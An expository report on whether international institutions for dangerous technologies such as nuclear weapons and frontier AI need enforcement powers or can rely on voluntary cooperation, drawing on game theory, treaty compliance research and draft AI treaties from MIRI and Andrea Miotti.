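# Whether international institutions for powerful technology need enforceable powers or can work through voluntary cooperation

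## The question and the terms it needs

International institutions are the treaties, organisations and standing arrangements through which states agree on common rules. States have set them up for mail, radio frequencies, air traffic and nuclear material. When a technology can do great harm, states must also decide how much power the institution will have over its members. They can create a body that inspects, decides and punishes, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. Or they can exchange promises that nobody can enforce, as they have in most international arrangements on advanced AI so far.

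An institution strong enough to stop violators gives likely violators good reason not to join, while promises without penalties are easy to sign and, for the same reason, easy to drop. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000), an economist's study of environmental treaties, traces the difficulty to sovereignty. A state can stay out of a treaty, and even after it ratifies one, there is often no authority that can make it comply, as a court can with firms that sign a contract. In that sense every treaty is voluntary. This report uses "voluntary cooperation" in its usual, narrower sense, to mean joint action based on promises that carry no legal penalty and that any party can drop at will.

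### Five kinds of strength

An institution's strength has at least five parts, although people talk about "strong" and "weak" institutions as if there were a single scale. An institution can have plenty of one part and almost none of the rest.

A rule has legal force if it binds states under international law. The UN climate convention of 1992 has legal force, but *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) describes the obligations it created as minor, mainly reporting and review. The decision rule determines who can stop the institution from acting. Under unanimity any member can, under a veto system any one of a privileged few can, and under majority voting no single member can. The UN General Assembly votes by majority and gives nobody a veto, but most of what it passes is only a recommendation.

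Verification means checking whether members keep their promises, by inspection, monitoring or reporting. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions, although the treaty has never entered into force. Sanctions are penalties that others impose on a rule-breaker, and they don't require an institution. The United States has kept up a trade embargo against Cuba since the early 1960s on its own authority, despite yearly UN General Assembly votes calling for its end. An institution may also own or operate the technology itself, though most only supervise the people who do. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs accelerators for its member states but has no power to stop anyone else from building one.

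So the designers of an institution choose a combination of features. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, lists several of these choices as separate open questions, including whether to found a formal organisation or begin with an informal club, and whether members should vote by consensus or by simple majority. A government might well accept one feature and refuse another, for example by admitting inspectors but rejecting any vote on whether to punish it.

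An institution's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states give it. A mandate is concentrated when one body makes binding decisions that no single member can block. Enforcement means penalizing a state or company that breaks a rule, or physically stopping it. The Baruch Plan would have given one body the power to make binding rules, carry out inspections, punish violations without a veto, and own the dangerous nuclear plants. The UN Security Council can also make binding decisions and impose severe sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, a difference that is lost if both bodies are simply called "strong".

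### Depth and participation

An agreement's depth is separate from the power available to enforce it. Depth is how far an agreement requires members to act differently than they would have without it. This definition follows *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which applies it to treaties that cut tariffs, pollution or arms. Suppose two countries would charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. A treaty that lowers the rate to 95 per cent is shallow, however solemn its wording, and one that lowers it to 65 per cent is much deeper.

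The words "without it" make the definition hard to apply, because nobody can observe what the states would have done if they had never signed. Downs and colleagues suggest taking the situation on the day of signature as the baseline, or extending the earlier trend, and admit that either estimate is crude. For a fast-moving technology, the two baselines can give opposite answers. A cap on the computing power used to train AI models, fixed at today's highest level, would require nothing from anyone on the day of signature but might require a great deal two years later.

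Bernauer and colleagues use "depth" more broadly, and count monitoring and enforcement among its dimensions. That suits their study of which treaty features deter states. But it doesn't suit the question of whether deep promises need enforcement, because it already counts enforcement as part of depth. On the narrower meaning, a binding treaty can be shallow, and an unenforceable pledge to stop building something can be very deep, at least on paper.

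Participation also covers both how many states join and whether those with most of the relevant capability are among them. Bernauer and colleagues measure it by counting ratifications. That would be the right measure for the mail, since each new member adds addresses that a letter can reach, but it can mislead badly for a dangerous technology that few states hold. Suppose three states hold 90 per cent of the world's capacity to build some weapon. A treaty signed by every other state would cover only 10 per cent of that capacity, far less than a treaty among the three alone. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, notes that scholars often call the middle of the nineteenth century an era of free trade, although major states including the United States and Russia took no part in it.

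### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

Whether an agreement needs enforcement depends on what a member would gain by breaking it. In a coordination problem, a member gains nothing, because everyone wants to do what the others are doing and they only need to settle on a rule. In a cooperation problem, each party gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. Stein calls this second kind "collaboration" and concludes that it needs some way to watch for cheating and secure compliance, while coordination agreements are self-enforcing.

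The mail is a good example of coordination. According to the Universal Postal Union's *Factsheet about the UPU* (2018), fifteen European and American countries met in Paris in 1863 and laid down some principles but did not reach an agreement. Eleven years later, twenty-two nations met at the invitation of the Swiss government and signed the Treaty of Berne, which founded the Union. It now has 192 members. Under the Constitution of the Universal Postal Union (2021), the members form "a single postal territory" with guaranteed freedom of transit. According to the Universal Postal Union (2026), this means that each country must treat mail passing between two other countries like its own.

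In a simple version of the problem, two countries each choose between two postal standards, X and Y. In each cell of the table below, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's, and higher is better.

| | B uses standard X | B uses standard Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses standard X** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses standard Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

A prefers that both use X, and B prefers that both use Y, so they may bargain for years over which to use. But once they have settled on X, B's payoff would fall from 3 to 1 if it switched to Y alone. Stein counts such a rule as self-enforcing only if leaving it immediately hurts the party that leaves, and the harm comes from leaving itself rather than from retaliation. For example, if a post office adopts labels that no foreign sorting machine can read, it is worse off the same day.

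The Union can therefore manage even though its strengths are uneven. Its Constitution admits no reservations (opt-outs from particular clauses), according to the Universal Postal Union's *Overview of the Acts of the Union*, so its legal force is high. Yet the Union describes its own role as advisory, mediating and liaison. Cooperation is harder over what one post office owes another for delivering its letters, because a country can gain at its partners' expense.

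An arms limit has a different structure. Two rival states agree to cap their missiles at a certain number, and each then chooses whether to comply.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. So A does better by breaking the limit whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both break it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

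The table also shows roughly what verification and sanctions are for. If we treat the numbers as amounts, a state always gains exactly 1 by breaking the limit. A penalty larger than 1, if it were certain, would then make keeping the limit the better choice, whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be larger than 2 to have the same effect on average, and if they catch one in ten, larger than 10. Better inspection therefore allows milder punishment, but inspection changes nothing in this table if violators face no consequences of any kind.

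States can also punish each other without any central body, by withdrawing their own cooperation for a while. Downs and colleagues model two countries that start from tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them by the same amount. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a number of rounds. A cut of 5 per cent needs a threatened punishment of only two rounds to hold. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Past a cut of about 37 per cent, even the threat to abandon the treaty for ever is not enough. These figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs and don't carry over to missiles or AI, but the more general result is that deeper agreements are harder to hold together within a cooperation problem.

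Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, calls it a mistake to assume that every serious international problem looks like the second table. Barrett criticizes the opposite mistake of inferring that cooperation in general can't be so hard because states solve many coordination problems. Some arrangements contain both kinds of problem, such as Barrett's example of a treaty that restricts trade with non-members. Once enough countries have joined, each remaining country prefers to join too, which resembles coordination, but members may still be tempted to shirk the costly work that the treaty exists to get done.

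The subject matter doesn't decide the type either. A textbook chapter, CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, sets out two versions of a climate policy game in which China and the United States each choose between restricting emissions and carrying on as usual. In one version, each country does better by carrying on whatever the other does, and both end up badly off. In the other, each country's best choice depends on what the other does. The two versions have the same countries and options and differ only in the payoffs, which governments in real life have to guess.

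### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a letter, so a rule aimed at a single use will miss many others. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explain in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* why the risks cross borders. People in one country can use a model built in another to design a dangerous chemical or attack a computer network, and an accident with a widely used system can spread to other countries. A state that regulates its own companies well is therefore still exposed to risks from companies elsewhere. Building frontier models is also very expensive, so few companies, in few countries, can do it. An agreement that excludes those states and companies would not cover most frontier development, even if many other states signed it.

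The number of builders who can reach any given level of capability is small at first, but it will grow. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes $100 million of computing today would take $1 million in four years. A treaty among the leading builders could cover a danger when it first appears, but many builders outside the treaty could later create the same danger.

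It is disputed whether governing AI is more like limiting arms, where states can gain by cheating, or like cooperating on a shared interest. Ho and colleagues expect the geopolitical benefits of rapid AI development to discourage states from regulating it adequately, as in arms limitation, but they also allow that the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the major powers. A government has little to gain from cheating on a safety rule if it is convinced that an unsafe model would hurt its own country first, but a lot to gain if it expects a decisive lead over its rivals. Both beliefs probably exist, sometimes within one government.

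There are three positions on what to do. Those who favour compulsion hold that states need a body with a concentrated mandate and the power to inspect and punish, because if breaking a rule brings an advantage, someone who can bear the consequences will eventually break it. Those who favour voluntary cooperation hold that the states that matter most will only join arrangements they are free to leave, and that openness and repeated dealings can change their conduct without penalties. Those who favour a club, a limited group whose members get benefits that outsiders are denied, hold that a few capable states should agree on rules and make membership valuable enough that others want to join and follow them.

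## The case for a body that can compel

Supporters of compulsion begin with the size of the harm, but most of their argument is about incentives. It runs in four steps:

1. With some technologies, a single violator can do catastrophic harm to everyone, including the states that kept the rules.
2. Breaking the rules pays even when all the others keep them, and it often pays more as more of them do.
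3. A promise without a penalty doesn't take that gain away.
4. So somebody must be able to detect violations and stop them in time.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the American study on which the Baruch Plan drew, reasoned in much the same way about atomic energy.

### How far the argument depends on the technology

With most shared problems, one violator can't ruin everything. If one country keeps overfishing after the others have stopped, most of the fish still recover. A single violator is more dangerous with nuclear weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them despite the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has so far survived this, but Scher and colleagues doubt that it would survive even one artificial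 superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because nobody knows how to align such a system with human values. If they are right, a ban that every capable country but one obeys mostly delays the danger. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the delay might be a couple of years.

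Fishing is also the simplest example of a gain from not complying that grows as others comply, since the more boats stay in harbour, the more fish there are for the one that goes out. Arms are a less clear case. In the missile table above, the gain is the same whether or not the rival arms, because catching up with an armed rival is worth as much as getting ahead of an unarmed one. The gain grows only if the sole holder of a weapon gets something extra, such as a decisive lead. The argument for compulsion also works with a constant gain, but if the gain grows, the last few states outside a treaty have the most to win by staying out, just when the treaty is close to succeeding.

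The claim that one violator can harm everyone is in some tension with the claim that violations pay. If superintelligence kills everybody, it also kills the people who built it, so the cheat gains nothing. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory for this reason. A government that fully agreed with them would keep to the limit without inspectors, so compulsion is mainly for governments that agree only in part. Suppose a government values a decisive lead at 10 and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. It would expect to gain by going ahead if it put the chance of catastrophe below about 9 per cent. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. With these invented values, small differences of opinion about the risk would lead governments to opposite decisions, and without compulsion the most optimistic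 government would decide for all the others.

In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the threat of retaliation holds treaties together. That threat works only if there are later rounds in which to retaliate. If a violator can gain an unbeatable lead in a single move, or cause a disaster, withdrawing cooperation afterwards would come too late to matter. This is the best argument for a body that can stop a violation while it is under way, but it applies only to technologies where a violation is quick and hard to reverse.

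None of this requires an international body, because a powerful state could do the detecting and stopping itself. Supporters of such a body must also argue that states won't believe one another's accusations, and that several governments acting separately might act too late or against the wrong country.

### Why a good record of compliance proves little

An obvious reply is that states already keep most of their treaties, usually without anyone forcing them to. In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and other scholars argued from this record that most violations come from unclear wording, a lack of means to comply, or social and economic changes that no government controls, and that advice and assistance work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues, who call this group the managerial school, accept that compliance is high but dispute the conclusions these scholars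 draw from it.

They compare the mistake to one a school board member might make after a cut in the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect its members to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the treaties required little.

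Downs and colleagues find that many arms control agreements required states to change little. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at about the level that the two sides had already built or begun, and allowed more missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Similarly, they say that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted those chemicals.

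States have sometimes promised more. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Downs and colleagues describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, also had the worst record of violations. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about a fifth larger than announced. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about the ones it knew about.

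Oil tankers are a more successful example. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as the rules allowed. States then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which were expensive for shipowners and reduced cargo space. A ship without the right certificate risked detention in port, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was also much easier to check, because inspectors could look for the tanks instead of trying to monitor ships at sea. Detection and punishment improved together, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

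Some arms treaties have made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. In the INF Treaty of 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only when compared with the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer exists. That answer is weaker for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it broke up. They also concede that the most effective enforcement may well be decentralised, as it was when individual ports detained tankers. Their work is good evidence that deep commitments often need penalties, but much weaker evidence that one central body has to impose them.

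### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed AI proposal of this kind is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, with a commentary on each article. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the institute worked mostly on technical AI safety until it turned towards policy in 2023. Under the treaty, states would halt progress towards superintelligence until they could develop it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and propose a series of smaller steps towards it.

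The draft limits the amount of computation developers may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The last column of the table shows how long a training run would take on sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

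| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban, with possible exemptions | More than two years |

The ban would limit training to less computation than was used to train existing frontier models. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

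To make the limits enforceable, each member would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into facilities it has declared. Private owners could keep their chips. Inspectors would have continuous access, and members would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

A limit on computation alone would not stay effective, because the computation needed to train an equally good model keeps falling, by a factor of three each year on Scher and colleagues' estimate. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

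An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system from day to day. Requiring both countries' consent makes some rules stricter and others weaker. A medium-sized training run would need approval from both countries' inspectors, so either country could block it. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site, would need the consent of both governments on the Council. Each could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, so the agreement concentrates authority over every country except the two with the most advanced AI industries.

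The Council's penalties have the same gap. It can impose extra monitoring on a violator, require it to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". The article on these actions invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and allows pre-emptive measures. The two council members could agree to use any of these penalties against a small country. Against each other, they would have to rely on their own intelligence services, which the draft amply provides for, and ultimately on their own force. The arrangement between Washington and Beijing would work much like a traditional arms control treaty, but with more inspectors.

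Countries that stay out would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would normally refuse to sell to them. They could still rent computing power inside member countries, under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. The draft rewards members as well as compelling them, because chip sales to members would normally go ahead.

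### Prohibition without a strong body

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a shorter ban with the same ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. It is stricter in one way, because it would prohibit possessing and using AI systems above the ceiling as well as developing them, whereas the MIRI draft would allow continued use of the 50 to 100 such models that existed by mid-2025.

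The treaty's means of enforcement are far weaker. States would report their own large stocks of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith about independent inspections and a future agency to verify compliance. They would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States or China could veto a response. The articles on enforcement and disputes contain no penalties. The treaty would legally bind its members to a very demanding promise, but they would still have to negotiate almost all the powers that could compel anyone to keep it.

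Miotti, who went on to found the nonprofit ControlAI, argued in a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and work with other countries on an international ban. Each member would police its own territory, and together they could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders. He thinks this is feasible because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them, and large data centres are visible by satellite. He expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to make it infeasible, possibly within a few years.

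Miotti's essay proposes no central body or voting rule, so it is unclear who would act if a leading member cheated. He argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government. But if all governments agreed, they would hardly need sanctions. His plan is easier to start than MIRI's, but it doesn't settle who would act against a cheating member, as a body with a concentrated mandate is supposed to do.

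### Capture, abuse and mistakes that nobody can correct

A body that can stop anyone is also a target for capture. Its strongest member might use it against competitors, its officials might abuse their powers, and it might choose the wrong policy, with no rival institution to show that another works better.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other international institutions. By centralisation they mean how far the governance of an issue sits within a single global institution. Such an institution could hold all the tasks and have hardly any power to compel, but most of the dangers they describe get worse when it is powerful as well.

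They argue that a single institution can be easier to capture, because lobbyists need to influence only one place, and they cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But they add that dividing the work among many bodies doesn't reliably prevent capture, since rich states and companies can send people to every meeting while smaller ones can't.

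In the MIRI draft, the two strongest members, the United States and China, would control the institution from the start, so they wouldn't need to capture it. Scher and colleagues say openly that the structure reflects where power lies. An Indian or French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to the technical body, which passes everything it receives to Washington and Beijing. The company would then need written permission from inspectors of both governments, whose own companies may be its competitors. The technical body could also exempt activities that its Director-General considers safe, even those above the general ban's threshold. The two governments appoint and can recall the Director-General, and the voting rule would not prevent them from arranging exemptions for their own projects and refusing everyone else's.

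These powers could also be abused. Officials would interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work, and the technical body could redraw the boundaries of forbidden research. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence. That presumption, together with the article on pre-emptive self-defence, could give a government a pretext for attacking a rival's data centres. The victim could complain to the Executive Council that the attacker had misused protective actions, but the attacker might be a member of the council.

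Cihon and colleagues warn that central institutions can be brittle. They cite the International Labour Organization, which had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. An institution that fails without collapsing can also block a better one. Setting up an institution may also take many years. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. If the computation needed for a given AI capability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 177,000 in those eleven years, and a limit on computation that seemed cautious when talks began would be useless by the time it took effect.

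A ban on research can also prevent people from discovering that the ban is wrong. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as guesses that need further study. Suppose the threshold of 10²⁴ operations is far too low, and models trained with a hundred times as many operations would be harmless. The surest way to find out is to train one and study it, but no member could do that without an exemption.

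When countries set their own rules, each can use what the others learn to correct its own, as happens with medicines. This doesn't always work. Cihon and colleagues note that the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons from 1987, although these are potent greenhouse gases, and that the conflict with climate policy lasted for decades. Still, countries usually learn more from several independent attempts than from a single one.

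A country with looser rules is a useful experiment only if the world can survive a bad result; otherwise, it is the violator that the agreement exists to stop. The value of rival institutions therefore depends on how likely an irreversible disaster is, and people disagree about whether to have a ban at all because they disagree about that likelihood. If a ban proved unnecessary, governments could lift it after a decade, having lost ten years of benefits, unless those who control it had found reasons to keep it.

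### How far safeguards answer the objection

Designers can divide an enforcement body's powers. In the MIRI draft, the technical body proposes rules and the Council can reject them, while two rival governments watch each other. This arrangement protects each government against the other, but it doesn't help a third country when the two agree. Each division of power also adds a point where enforcement can stall.

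Supermajorities would protect third countries better. On a council of twelve that needs nine votes to act, a strong state would need eight partners to turn the institution against another country, and three to block action against itself. But a state that supplies much of the money, intelligence and chips can often find three partners. Strong states would also have to accept that others could outvote them, which the United States and China would not have to do under the MIRI draft.

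A remit fixed firmly enough to reassure critics would probably become obsolete within a few years, because the technology keeps changing. Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and they leave small training runs alone. But their draft lets the technical body revise its definitions and thresholds, subject to the Council, so that the remit can keep up. Miotti's 2023 treaty is likewise based on the assumption that dangerous systems will need less and less computation. An institution's influence can also spread while its formal remit stays the same. Cihon and colleagues report that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization, whose business is trade.

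The remedies that Cihon and colleagues suggest include expiry dates and periodic renegotiation. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This limited use of an expiry date is a sensible check on an official. An expiry date for the whole ban is riskier, because a state that wants to be free of the ban could simply wait for it to end and prepare in the meantime. Members could instead keep the prohibition in force and let only the most intrusive powers lapse unless renewed. If inspections lapsed, though, members would again have to trust each other's promises.

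Supporters of compulsion also answer that power over AI is gathering in a few hands anyway. Scher and colleagues expect that, without an agreement, a private company would build superintelligence, perhaps together with government agencies, and that one to ten people would control it. Miotti's essay describes a smaller case from 2026, when the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic. The company had to disable both, so the US government cut off users in other countries without any treaty giving it that power.

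This answer is partly right, because it is unfair to compare a flawed institution with a world in which nobody has power over anyone. But it depends on somebody being able to control a superintelligence, and the main argument for the ban is that nobody could. It is consistent to worry about both an accident and a seizure of power, but an institution that is good at preventing the first may be bad at preventing the second.

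A lot also depends on how the ban ends. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting it. The agency in Miotti's 2023 treaty would study very powerful systems itself, and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. Whoever controlled the agency at that point would have a head start over everyone else.

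The safeguards work best against hasty decisions and honest mistakes, because reviews and time limits give members a chance to reconsider. They offer some protection against officials who abuse their powers, but do little to restrain the members whose money, chip factories and intelligence services the institution needs to compel anyone else. That weakness may be acceptable to people who expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, because people could still reform a badly run ban. If the chance of that outcome were one in a thousand, the same institution would be much harder to defend, and nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to settle the disagreement.

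## The case for voluntary cooperation

Supporters of voluntary cooperation think that states usually break rules for reasons such as vague wording or a lack of trained staff, rather than for gain, as the argument for compulsion assumes. If they are right, the threat of punishment won't prevent most violations, and the states whose membership matters most may refuse to join a body that can punish them.

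### The managerial theory of compliance

The best-known version of this view is *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993). It belongs to the managerial school that Downs and colleagues criticise, which treats most broken rules as problems to manage rather than offences to punish. Abram Chayes had been the US State Department's chief lawyer during the Cuban missile crisis, and Antonia Chayes a senior Air Force official.

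They concede that nobody can measure how well states keep treaties overall. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a compliance rate. So they adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply, and give three reasons for it. Officials are busy, and following an agreed rule is easier than repeatedly reopening the question. A treaty usually suits its members reasonably well, because each spent years negotiating it and consulting its ministries. Governments also feel some obligation to obey the law, or at least find it awkward to argue openly for breaking it.

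Many apparent violations come from unclear wording. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, then the main trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese imports, the Nixon administration's lawyers invented an arrangement under which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their own sales. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the agreement. The example doesn't fit the theory perfectly, though, because the administration acted knowingly.

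States may also be unable to comply. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the figures without technical help, and fining them would not have produced the data. Rich countries can also fail to control their companies. UN inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, even though both countries had export controls. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty, because it would mostly need to change the conduct of companies.

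Some states comply late because changing an industry takes years, so an assessment at a single point in time can make a state that is on its way to complying look like it is cheating.

Chayes and Chayes therefore aim for acceptable rather than perfect compliance. They compare treaties to American interstate highways, where the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police don't mind. They expect states to be stricter about security treaties, because more depends on them. But the comparison fails for any technology that lets one violator do irreversible harm to everyone. It works much better for late reports and incomplete registers.

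To improve compliance, they recommend clearer dispute procedures, technical and financial help, openness, and above all persuasion. Other governments ask a suspected violator to explain itself, then challenge its explanation. As its excuses run out, the violator has to choose between obeying the rule and openly defying it. Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it. However, persuasion was not the only pressure on Moscow, because the United States had tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar.

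Chayes and Chayes also report cases in which threats clearly mattered. Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. In 1989 it accepted a ban on the ivory trade, though it had a legal right to opt out, after the United States hinted at sanctions and other members threatened to move their next meeting away from Kyoto. This is consistent with the theory, which reserves coercion for egregious cases. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that scholars who emphasise shared norms hardly rule out coercion. They reject making it the institution's main tool.

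The claim that deliberate violations are rare has weaker support. Chayes and Chayes appeal mostly to general familiarity with foreign affairs and to a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty interesting cases of a seriously inconvenient commitment. Deliberate violations may be rare for treaties in general, but limits on a technology that promises a decisive advantage would be unusually inconvenient.

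### Hard and soft law

International lawyers call a rule "hard" if it is legally binding, it is precise, and the parties have authorized a court or other third party to interpret and apply it. A rule weaker on any of these points is "soft". The category is loose, and Guzman and Meyer (2010) write in *International Soft Law* that scholars have not reached a consensus on the subject.

"Soft law" includes some binding treaties with weak obligations, as well as voluntary agreements. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding, but it asked members only to cooperate on research and policy as far as their means allowed. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, in which Western and Communist governments agreed on principles that included human rights, was by its own terms not binding. Chayes and Chayes still credit such human rights agreements with helping to set off the revolutions of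 the 1980s in Eastern Europe and Latin America.

Soft law is easier to agree on, because governments give up less control and often need no vote of parliament. It also suits a subject on which the facts are uncertain, since states can try a rule and change it when they learn more. States with different interests can sign the same text, each accepting as much as it can. Under the Paris Agreement on climate, for example, countries choose their own targets. These advantages matter for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but easy revision also makes it easy for governments to weaken what they agreed to.

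### How promises without penalties can work

Governments that disagree about a danger are unlikely to act on it together, so a joint scientific assessment can make agreement possible without forcing anyone. States signed only a vague convention on the ozone layer in 1985, but as scientists came to agree that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying it, states agreed in 1987 to cut them by 50 per cent. Shared evidence might also narrow governments' disagreements about AI, but some of the most useful evidence is secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex safety technologies required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

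Published standards also help by making one choice obvious. If several tests for dangerous AI capabilities are about equally good, companies and governments may all adopt the one they expect the others to use. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point. It needs no enforcement as long as nobody gains by using a different test, as with postal standards. But a focal point can't make a company withhold a profitable model that fails the test.

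Reputation gives a state a reason to keep even a burdensome promise. Without the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Soviet Union could legally have built a missile defence system, and the United States would probably have responded with its own system or some other limited step. No court could have punished the Soviet Union for building the same system in breach of the treaty, but Chayes and Chayes argue that the breach would have damaged relations across the board for a long time. Reputation works best between governments that expect to need each other's trust on other matters.

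Reciprocity means that each side keeps its promise as long as the other does, and it can be worked out roughly with the missile table from the first section. Two states that keep the limit get 3 each, two that break it get 2 each, and a lone cheat gets 4. Suppose they face this choice again and again, and that after any cheating both arm for good. A cheat gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. If *p* is the chance, after each round, that another will follow, the expected loss is

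*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*).

This is at least 1 when *p* is a half or more. So the limit can hold without outside enforcement if there is at least an even chance of another round each time. Now suppose a lone cheat gets 10, because it gains a long lead over its rival. The immediate gain is then 7, and *p* must be at least seven eighths. If the lead lets the winner end the contest, there are no later rounds and reciprocity fails.

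Reputation and reciprocity both depend on someone noticing violations. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai summarises the usual theory as holding that international institutions help mainly by supplying information about who complies. A body that cannot punish violators can therefore still make others more likely to punish them. This gives even people who reject a concentrated mandate a good reason to support verification.

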